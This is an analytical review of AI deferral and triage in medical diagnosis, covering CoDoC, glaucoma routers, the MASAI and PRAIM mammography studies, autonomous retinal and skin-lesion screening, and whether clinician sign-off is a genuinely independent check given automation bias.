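A hospital usually can't retrain the diagnostic software it buys. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which wraps around an existing product and so avoids the need to retrain it. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the work in July 2023. CoDoC receives only the product's confidence score for an image, then either accepts the product's result or sends the case through the ordinary clinical workflow.

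For each past case, the developers need the software's score, the true outcome and the clinicians' decision. They use these to estimate whether the software or the clinicians would do better at each possible score, given a chosen weighting of sensitivity against specificity. CoDoC defers to the clinicians at the scores where they are estimated to do better.

The cut-offs are hard to set because cancers are rare. Of the 12,169 British examinations used to set CoDoC's parameters, 243 showed cancer. With so few cancers, many pairs of cut-offs fit the records equally well, and most will do worse on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores, so that one deferral region fits the data best.

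They tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 other women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred a case, they used the decision from the original double reading.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC set for higher sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
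| CoDoC set for higher specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC saved about 1.4 human readings per examination, which Dvijotham and colleagues describe in their preprint as a 66% reduction in workload. They also claim 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in their results imply a reduction of about a fifth. The setting with higher sensitivity would have found about 14 more of the 414 cancers and recalled about 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues class the lower specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. That label means very little in screening, because a five-point drop from 96.1% would more than double the false positives.

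CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial products tested for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. With the other two, no deferral policy that used the confidence score could have brought a significant improvement. This is an important limit on any wrapper of this kind, because processing the score can't help if the score doesn't indicate where clinicians do better than the software.

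The mammography test used real decisions by clinicians, but no clinician used CoDoC, and the readers had read every examination rather than only deferred ones. Google DeepMind (2023) itself refers to "hypothetical medical settings".

A later system for staging liver fibrosis, or scarring, from CT scans also chooses between a model and a radiologist. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, the radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at early fibrosis. Any deferral system relies on the model and the specialist making different errors. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

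### Learned deferral compared with uncertainty measures

If a plain uncertainty score works as well as learned deferral, a service can skip the extra training. Wundram and Baumgartner compared two learned methods, including Liu and colleagues' method, with five uncertainty measures on 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They checked whether accuracy on the remaining images improved as each method deferred more. They used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because a model that called every eye healthy would score about 97% on plain accuracy.

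Both learned methods deferred the right images at low deferral rates, but accuracy on the remaining images fell once the deferral rate passed about 15% for one method and 40% for the other. Small changes in the cost setting also changed the deferral rate sharply, and each new setting required training another model. Liu and colleagues' method learned the shortcut of deferring mostly glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

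Three of the uncertainty measures, including the distance of the model's output from 0.5, worked as intended in that accuracy rose as the system deferred more images. But the models were overconfident, so most uncertainty values were close to zero, and a slight change in the threshold sometimes made the system defer everything.

Wundram and Baumgartner then added noise or blur to the images. Blur made little difference, but with noise, Liu and colleagues' method consistently deferred images that it would have classified correctly. For the other learned method, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes led to fewer deferrals. Only two uncertainty measures still worked as expected with noise. The better one was SWAG, which derives many slightly different versions of a model from a single training run. The other, a Bayesian neural network, produced such small uncertainty values that a service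 would have to set its threshold at the fourth or fifth decimal place.

The study didn't test deferral on the photographs from the unfamiliar camera, where every model had failed. So its evidence on unfamiliar data comes from images with artificial noise and blur, which a hospital is less likely to face than a new camera.

The comparison is also limited as evidence against learning to defer, because the losses used to train the two learned methods contain a fixed penalty for deferring and no record of any expert's decisions. In Soen and colleagues' terms, this is closer to learning to reject. The study shows that these methods were poor at predicting the model's own errors. It does not test whether knowledge of a specialist's strengths improves deferral, which is the main reason for using learned deferral.

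A service may be able to change its deferral rate without training a new model each time. Soen and colleagues leave the diagnostic model fixed and train a separate scorer that compares it with the expert. The service can then adjust the rate by moving a threshold on that score. In their experiments, the method was competitive with common alternatives and more robust when they corrupted the data in various ways.

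### Routing among several specialists

Specialists differ in skill, fees and working hours, so a system may also have to choose whom to ask. The glaucoma router by Zhan uses a fixed AI classifier and twelve experts. Its inputs include the classifier's output and uncertainty, the image quality, a measure of how unfamiliar the image is, and the size of the optic cup relative to the optic disc, which tends to grow in glaucoma. One part of the router determines whether to defer a case to an expert, and the other distributes deferred cases among the experts available for each image.

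During training, the router received a penalty of 2 for each missed glaucoma case, 1.5 for each false referral, and a set amount for each expert it used. Further penalties applied if it deferred more than a target share of cases or sent nearly all of them to the same expert. The busiest expert received 24.7% of the deferred cases, compared with 87.6% under one competing method.

On 899 test photographs, accuracy was 75.5% for the AI alone and 96.0% with the router, which deferred 43.7% of the cases. This was a favourable run, as accuracy averaged 94.7% over ten runs with different random starting points.

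Most of the experts' decisions were simulated. The test photographs came from three collections, and only the 336 from India had real diagnoses, made by five ophthalmologists. For 400 photographs from a Chinese collection, Zhan generated decisions from experts' outlines of the optic disc and cup, and required a minimum number of experts to be correct on each image. For the remaining 163, from Singapore, Zhan reused decisions that experts had made, or were simulated to have made, on similar-looking eyes with the same true diagnosis. This method uses the correct answer to simulate the experts' decisions, so the gain on the Singaporean images, from 49.1% to 92.6%, is weak evidence about human review.

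The Indian photographs are more informative. Accuracy on them rose from 73.2% to 95.8%, and the reported rates imply that false referrals fell from 86 to 6, but missed glaucomas rose from four to eight. Under Zhan's weights, this is a clear improvement. If a miss counted as 50 times as bad as a false referral, as in the breast cancer example, the AI alone would have done better, even before counting the expense of the experts. A router trained with that weighting would presumably behave differently, so a service needs to check which weights the developers used before adopting one.

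The same photographs show why high accuracy on settled cases is not enough. The router left 171 photographs to the AI, which classified about 98.2% of them correctly. The figures imply that the AI called all 171 eyes healthy and so missed all three cases of glaucoma in the group.

Zhan also examined which cases were hard for humans. As images became less familiar or the AI less certain, the AI's errors became much more costly, while the experts' average cost stayed fairly stable. When the anatomy pointed more strongly to glaucoma, costs rose for nearly every method. This fits the idea that specialists help most when the image is unfamiliar or the AI is uncertain, and less when the disease is ambiguous. However, the simulation made the Chinese collection's experts less accurate on borderline anatomy by design, so the data don't independently confirm that specialists help less with ambiguous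 disease.

### Waiting for more information

A system can also postpone a diagnosis instead of passing the case to another person. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small language model to follow a conversation between a patient and medical staff. After every two utterances, the model either withholds a diagnosis or names one. In terms of the cost-based rule, the drawback of deferring is delay, and the benefit is whatever the patient or staff mention next.

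Training conversations have a final diagnosis but no label for when it became clear. Ge and colleagues estimated that moment as the earliest point from which a diagnostic model gave the right answer in at least 75% of repeated attempts until the end of the conversation. They excluded the opening exchanges, where a correct answer would be a lucky guess. They first trained the model to wait before that point and to answer after it. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring each whole conversation. A correct first diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4.5 and giving none lost 1.5. The score also rewarded early answers and answers that stayed correct.

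On transcripts of 60 simulated emergency calls, the first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of cases and came, on average, 22% of the way through the transcript. On 69 conversations from history-taking examinations, it was right in 51.2% of cases. Claude Opus 5, a much larger general-purpose model, was more accurate with instructions alone, at 82.8% and 53.6%, but its later answers were wrong slightly more often.

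The system never hands a case over, so the simulation involved patients, not specialists. The 4,411 emergency conversations used for training were synthetic, and the emergency test calls were exercises. One clinician with emergency training read the 60 calls in the same instalments as the model. In the run used for comparison, the model's first diagnosis was right more often than the clinician's (75.0% to 68.3%), but the clinician did better on the complete conversation (90.0% to 80.0%). The clinician also judged the model's sequence of answers harmful in 20 of the 60 calls. The most common complaint was a wrong diagnosis, and some complaints concerned timing or later changes to the model's answer. These results are early indications at best, because they come from one rater and 60 exercises.

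### More deferred cases than specialists can read

The cost-based rule sets the cost of a review at 0.3 and assumes that a specialist is always available. If a service defers 60 cases a day and its specialists can read only 50, it has to change the rule or let a queue form.

Changing the rule amounts to raising the penalty assigned to each review until specialists can handle the number of deferred cases. They keep the cases in which their opinion is most useful. With the 85%/95% specialist, a penalty of 0.5 narrows the band from 0.008–0.077 to 0.013–0.053. At a penalty of about 0.78, the band closes around the recall threshold of 0.02.

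The new band is worse for the women just outside it. Of 1,000 women with a risk of 0.01, ten have cancer. At the original price, a specialist would review all 1,000 and find eight or nine of the cancers. At the higher price, the software clears them all, including the ten with cancer. Women with a risk of 0.06, just above the band, are now recalled without a specialist review. This means less work for the readers but more for the assessment clinic, where the same specialists may be needed.

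Zhan's experiments suggest that capping deferrals does little harm unless the cap is tight. Without a cap, the router deferred 50.3% of cases on average and was 94.6% accurate. A 40% target reduced deferrals to 34.2% and accuracy to 94.2%. With a 25% target, the router deferred 20.1% of cases, accuracy fell to 89.7%, and the clinical cost of its errors was about three-quarters higher than without a cap. When Zhan trained the router on clinical costs alone, it deferred 96.4% of cases and was slightly less accurate than the full version, so including a price for specialists' time can improve the selection of cases as well as save money.

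A service can limit specialist review by fixing the band in advance, but the daily workload then varies. It can instead rank each day's cases by the expected benefit of review and defer the top 50 to specialists. This keeps the workload steady, but whether a specialist reads a woman's mammogram then depends partly on who else was screened that day.

If the service keeps the original band, the backlog in the example grows by ten cases a day. After 20 working days, 200 cases are waiting and a new case waits four days for a reader. Queues also form when capacity is sufficient on average, because cases arrive unevenly. In a textbook queue with one reader and random arrivals, the average wait is 4 times the reading time when the reader is busy 80% of the time, 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. A service that sets its threshold to use every minute of its specialists' time is therefore likely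 to have long waits.

Delay changes which cases are worth deferring, since it mainly harms women who have cancer. If waiting adds a loss of 2 for each of them, the expected loss from deferral in the example is 0.35 + 9.45p. The lower limit for deferral barely changes, but the upper limit falls from 0.077 to 0.062. Women between those two upper limits do better with immediate recall than with waiting for a specialist, if the assessment clinic has room. It makes sense to read the remaining deferred cases in order of risk, starting with the highest.

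A shortage of specialists is most dangerous when the AI gets worse. Zhan's router deferred 24.5% of the photographs from the collection on which the classifier was trained and 79.8% of those from Singapore, where the classifier was wrong about half the time. A clinic staffed for the first figure would have more than three times the work if deferrals rose to the second. In Zhan's design, the AI's result stands if no expert is available. This keeps cases moving, but it would let the AI decide the cases for which it is least reliable when its overall accuracy has also dropped. A screening service could instead hold such cases or suspend automatic decisions until it has found the cause of the surge. Either option requires more readers than the service needs on a normal day.

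## Results from breast, eye and skin screening

AI can save specialists time in screening in two ways. It can decide the examinations for which its output is certain and leave the rest to specialists (*deferral by uncertainty*), or it can limit second readings to examinations with a high risk score (*extra reading by risk*). Studies of either approach may report that specialists read less without fewer cancers being detected, but the two approaches send different patients to specialists.

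Three large mammography studies examined different ways of combining AI with radiologists' readings. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues used Dutch records to simulate deferring cases to radiologists when the AI was uncertain, as described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The Swedish MASAI trial tested assigning extra readings according to risk. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study in which two radiologists read every mammogram and an AI alert could prompt one of them to look again.

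| Study | No radiologist | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch simulation | 38.1% | None | 61.9% |
| MASAI, AI group | None | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| PRAIM, AI group | None | None | All |

If the AI gives a woman a very high score with certainty, two radiologists read her mammogram in MASAI, while in the Dutch design the AI recalls her without any radiologist reading it. A woman with a middling, uncertain score gets one reader in MASAI and two in the Dutch design. If her score is clearly low, she gets one reader in MASAI and none in the Dutch design. MASAI therefore can't show whether it is safe to clear a woman whose images no radiologist has seen. Whether one reader is enough for an uncertain case can't be determined from the Dutch study.

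### Letting the AI decide when it is certain

Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, carried out in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening had found 332 cancers in these women, and another 34 were found between screening rounds. A trade summary, *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, describes the software as a non-commercial model that finds suspicious regions, rates each one and combines the ratings into a score from 1 to 100.

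The researchers tried eight measures of uncertainty. Some used Monte Carlo dropout, the method that deferred the wrong images in Wundram and Baumgartner's glaucoma study, and others were calculated directly from the model's probabilities. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. If the entropy was above one threshold, two radiologists read the examination. If it was below, a second threshold on the AI's score determined whether the woman was recalled. The researchers set both thresholds using half of the women, aiming to send as few examinations as possible to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did. They then tested the thresholds on the other half.

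With the combined system, radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations. The system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled about 23.7 women per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for double reading. When the AI decided every case, it recalled 52.8 per 1,000 to find about as many cancers. A split that ignored uncertainty and sent only the higher-scoring examinations to radiologists had to send them 91.1% of all examinations to match double reading. It may have done worse partly because it made no automatic recalls, which can make up for cancers missed among the automatic clearances.

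The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations it classed as certain and 0.87 on those it classed as uncertain. Its sensitivity on the uncertain examinations was lower than the radiologists', which supports deferring those examinations to them. However, cancer was less common in the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) than in the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000).

On the examinations where the AI was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these figures imply only about 77 cancers, so by chance the AI's measured sensitivity could be about eight percentage points too high or too low. The AI confidently cleared one woman whose cancer had been found by screening. One of her two radiologists had also read the mammogram as normal, but the other had flagged it, and arbitration led to her recall. She had ductal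 carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of breast cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts.

Deferral prevented errors for two other women, who both had cancer and had AI scores of 40 and 44. The AI would have cleared them on its own, but both outputs were uncertain, so radiologists would have read the images. The AI's recall threshold when it worked alone was therefore above 44. The score is clearly not a calibrated cancer risk, since no service would clear a woman with a 44% chance of cancer. With a threshold that high, high entropy and nearness to the threshold overlap much more than they do when recall starts at a risk of 3%. A hospital that applied the same entropy rule to a calibrated risk estimate could therefore get much worse results.

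Of every 1,000 women, the AI would have cleared about 376 on its own and recalled four or five. The reported rates imply that around seven in ten of the women it recalled on its own had cancer, compared with fewer than three in ten of all recalled women. Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls, which would add only about five examinations per 1,000. Reviewing the clearances would undo the reduction in their workload. Verboom also notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

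The simulation reuses decisions that radiologists made when they read every examination. If software removed 38% of the examinations, including many of the obvious cancers, radiologists might read the rest differently. They might also need more time for each, so their workload might fall by less than 38%. Women whom the AI would have recalled but the radiologists cleared had no further tests at the time, so the data include any cancer among them only if it was found later.

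The uncertainty measure covers the rating of suspicious regions but not the step that finds them, so a tumour that the software overlooks entirely may not affect the uncertainty score. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom said that her figures would probably not apply directly to other countries, particularly the United States, where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

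### One reader or two, depending on the score

MASAI is much stronger evidence because it randomised women attending screening. Its software, Transpara, gave the top score of 10 to 3,800 examinations (7.2% of the AI group), which therefore had a second reader. Another 0.7% had no score, mostly because the software had failed, and went through standard double reading.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group. Readers knew each examination's score, and the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that region. Readers in either group could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

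The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with later results from Gommers and colleagues and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
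| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had shown an increase in cancer detection of about 20%, which just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more as the trial went on.

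The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as "non-inferior" if it raised this rate by at most 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval is just under 20%, so the trial narrowly met its criterion. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's announcement is headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases".

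The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Counting interval cancers as missed, sensitivity was 338/420 in the AI group and 262/355 in the control group. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain would therefore appear even if AI support had prevented no interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them leads to needless treatment.

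The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase in invasive cancers was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more low-grade DCIS than the control group, but it had nine more cases of intermediate-grade DCIS, some of which could be overdiagnosed. Gommers and colleagues also report 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 89 in the control group, but they do not claim that AI caused the difference.

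Every woman in the control group had two readers. No woman in the AI group had more than two, and most had fewer. The additional cancers must therefore have been found because of the scores and marks that the software showed the radiologists, not because of extra readings. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make readers less inclined to recall low-risk women and less likely to overlook something in high-risk ones. A hospital that uses the scores only to assign readers, and hides them from the readers, has no reason to expect to find 29% more cancers.

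ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, gives a rough comparison. It tested several ways of adding AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score sent the examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that when the AI replaced one of the two readers, ScreenTrustCAD found 4% more cancers than double reading did, with 4% fewer recalls. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the larger gain in MASAI may come from different software or from showing radiologists the AI information while they read.

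The radiologists in MASAI recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest 1% of AI scores, although they were instructed to recall all of these women except in cases of obvious false alarm. If they had been required to recall every one, the AI group would have had about 400 more recalls, many of them presumably false alarms.

Assigning a second reader by risk score also leaves many interval cancers with only one reader. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the software gave 87–90% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers scored lower and would have had a single reader in MASAI. Newer software may not help. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison, found that an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers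 with the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A second reader assigned by score therefore mostly reads the cancers that radiologists are already good at finding. Some of the other cancers may have been invisible on the images, so no reader could have found them.

MASAI used only one reading unit, one make of mammography machine and one AI product. The Swedish programme also recalls few women by international standards. A programme with less experienced single readers may not get the same results.

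### A second look after a normal reading

PRAIM used software called Vara in ordinary German screening at 12 sites. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 took part, and the analysis covers 461,818 of them. If either of the two radiologists found an examination suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

Vara tags about 60% of examinations as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and leaves those in between untagged. This resembles deferral by uncertainty, but in PRAIM radiologists read the tagged examinations too.

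The "safety net" applies to the suspicious group. The radiologist first reads the examination without seeing the AI's marks. An alert outlining the suspicious area appears only if she calls the examination normal, and she must then keep or change her decision.

| Step | Examinations | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations in the AI group | 260,739 | |
| Score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
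| Alert shown after a normal reading | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

An alert appeared in fewer than one in 100 examinations, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this may overstate the effect, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them anyway. Of the 204, 61 were DCIS, a higher share than among all cancers in the AI group.

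Radiologists kept their reading of normal in 1,156 of the examinations with an alert. Each decision may have spared a healthy woman a recall or delayed a cancer diagnosis, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to find out which.

Radiologists also overrode some of the software's "normal" tags. Of the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group, they sent 8,032 to the consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. The review found one cancer for every 95 women recalled, compared with about one in seven among all women recalled in the AI group. Whether this is a good use of specialists depends on how a service weighs a missed cancer against needless recalls.

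The count of 20 may also be lower than the number of cancers the "normal" tags would miss. In the control group, where both radiologists submitted their reports without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. But the numbers are small, and the way examinations ended up in the two groups could also explain the difference.

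The study's main weakness is that radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the others. They did so for practical reasons, such as the lack of a zoom function in the AI viewer for part of the study. As a result, the examinations read without AI contained more cancers from the start, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

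They used *overlap weighting* instead. For each examination, they estimated the probability that it would be read with AI support, given the radiologists involved and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group, and little to those that were almost certain to be in one particular group.

The weighting changes the results considerably. Before weighting, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.0, an increase of about 8%. After weighting, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was higher with AI than without it before weighting (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4) but slightly lower afterwards (37.4 compared with 38.3).

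Correction was clearly necessary, and the result held up when the researchers adjusted for further factors such as age and breast density. They also ran a placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the method removes the bias. It found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percent could have gone unnoticed. Eisemann and colleagues call their findings "unbiased and robust", but weighting can't guarantee that, because it can't correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing the software, such as when a radiologist moved an examination to her usual software because something in it looked odd. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Vara's manufacturer.

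PRAIM gives good evidence that the safety net helps radiologists find cancers they had initially missed, because the study recorded both the alerts and the diagnoses that followed. The size of the overall benefit is less certain. The study has no data on interval cancers yet, so it can't provide a sensitivity figure to compare with MASAI's.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. This simulation counts the cancers that radiologists found among the "normal" examinations but, like the Dutch one, not those that both the software and the radiologists missed.

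### Sending patients home without a specialist

Software already makes such decisions in eye screening. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it to give a result that no clinician has to interpret. Staff at a primary care practice photograph both eyes. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the practice refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient returns for screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to grade, staff can retake them, and a patient whose images remain ungradable also needs a specialist's examination.

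This design refers patients to a specialist based on the result and the image quality, so a patient whose retina is just below the software's cut-off goes home like one with a healthy retina. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It could grade 96.1% of the patients, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 100 of 1,000 gradable patients had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them and 84 patients without it. The 13 it missed would wait a year for their next screening. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software.

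The authorisation allows automatic results only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, who need to see a specialist whatever the photograph shows.

The UK's skin-lesion software DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) is also used to decide who needs a specialist. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* gives two reasons this is attractive: only 6.5% of more than 500,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in 2019/20 led to a diagnosis of skin cancer, and about a quarter of consultant dermatologist posts were vacant. DERM analyses a close-up photograph taken with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. It returns the most serious suspected diagnosis from a short list that includes melanoma, two other common skin cancers, several precancerous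 conditions and benign lesions.

Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) reported early results from two NHS hospitals in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, with a sensitivity for melanoma between 95% and 100%. Some of them worked for the manufacturer. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in a commentary that the manufacturer changed the algorithm partway through data collection, so the results describe two versions.

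*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent and independent data on the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital in north-west England from November 2024. Policy now allows NHS hospitals to let the software discharge patients on its own, but at this hospital a dermatologist remotely checks every proposed discharge. DERM does not assess patients there who are under 18 or have four or more lesions. It also excludes lesions that are ulcerated, larger than 2.3 cm, already biopsied, obscured by hair, tattoos or scars, or on the genitals, palms or soles.

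DERM sent 711 lesions straight to a dermatologist's clinic. A dermatologist reviewed the other 519 remotely. Of these, 208 were reviewed because the image was unsuitable for DERM, which is about one in six of all lesions and a much higher share than in the retinal trial. DERM would have discharged the other 311. The reviewing dermatologist agreed in 231 cases and sent 80 to the clinic, where 35 had a biopsy. The biopsies found four cancers: three basal cell carcinomas, which seldom spread, and one squamous cell carcinoma, which can.

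The review therefore caught at least one cancer for every 78 proposed discharges. With autonomous discharge, these four patients would have gone home without a dermatologist's decision, which also makes it harder to say who is responsible. The true number of cancers may be higher, because the study had no biopsies from the 231 patients the dermatologist discharged.

The same gap affects the reported sensitivity of 95.3%. Earnshaw and colleagues calculated it from 353 biopsied lesions, so a cancer that both the software and the reviewer dismissed doesn't count as a miss. The specificity of 21% is misleadingly low, because the calculation leaves out harmless lesions that nobody found suspicious. Dermatologists had a sensitivity of 88.5% on the same lesions, but that figure reflects only the first diagnosis on the request form. Patients whose cancer wasn't listed first were still diagnosed,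 because the dermatologists had been suspicious enough to order a biopsy.

The study provides very little evidence about people with darker skin. Only 20 of the 1,230 entries record the patient's ethnicity as Asian or African, and 195 record no ethnicity.

The software's safety also depends on what a hospital does with each label. DERM labelled the lesions of three patients with cancer as actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. One of the three had an invasive melanoma. All three saw a dermatologist because this hospital sends patients with that label to the clinic. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a hospital that gives actinic keratosis low priority might see such patients only after a long delay.

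## Whether the specialist's review is an independent check

The dermatologists who checked DERM's proposed discharges sent about a quarter of those lesions to the clinic, and four turned out to be cancers. A hospital would gain almost nothing from the same check if a hurried doctor opened each case, saw that the software recommended discharge and clicked "agree". Its records would still show that a specialist had approved every decision.

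### Conditions for an independent review

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a clinician can comply with rules requiring a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, notes that most current frameworks, including its own, rely on a clinician to supervise, validate and sign off the AI's output.

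A review is an independent check to the extent that it meets five conditions.

| Condition | Independent review | Signature on the AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can make this diagnosis without the AI | Any authorised clinician can sign |
| Time | Enough to read the whole case | Enough to read the AI's result |
| Evidence | The original images, earlier images and the patient's history | The AI's result, perhaps with a highlighted area |
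| Separate judgement | The reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's output, or never sees it | The reviewer starts from the AI's output |
| Freedom to disagree | The reviewer can override the AI, and care follows her decision | Disagreeing is difficult or has no effect |

Two published lists of conditions for clinician oversight are similar, but both leave out an important requirement, a separate judgement by the clinician. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that calls for knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. A clinician could meet every condition on either list and still start from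 the AI's answer each time.

Suppose software misses 20 of every 100 cancers, and a specialist reading without it misses 15%. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, she finds 17 of the 20 cancers it missed. If seeing the result "normal" makes her less attentive, and she then misses 60% of those 20, she finds only eight. Her record of unaided reading is the same in both cases, so the hospital can't tell from it how good a check she provides.

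When two readers work separately, neither passes errors on to the other, but both may still miss the same tumour because some tumours are hard for anyone to see.

Human colleagues can pass on errors too. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A second radiologist who knows the first one's opinion therefore has some of the same difficulty judging the case independently as one who knows the AI's.

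### When the AI's output is on the screen

The clearest figures on how automation bias varies with experience come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reports. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed these grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

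| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still graded over half of the mammograms incorrectly. A hospital that lets junior doctors check the AI could therefore see good results for a long time and learn very little about what happens when the AI is wrong.

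The table exaggerates the harm in one respect, because it compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, and part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping. Sánchez also points out that AI products in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the result. A lower error rate means fewer misleading suggestions, but it also gives radiologists more reason to trust each one.

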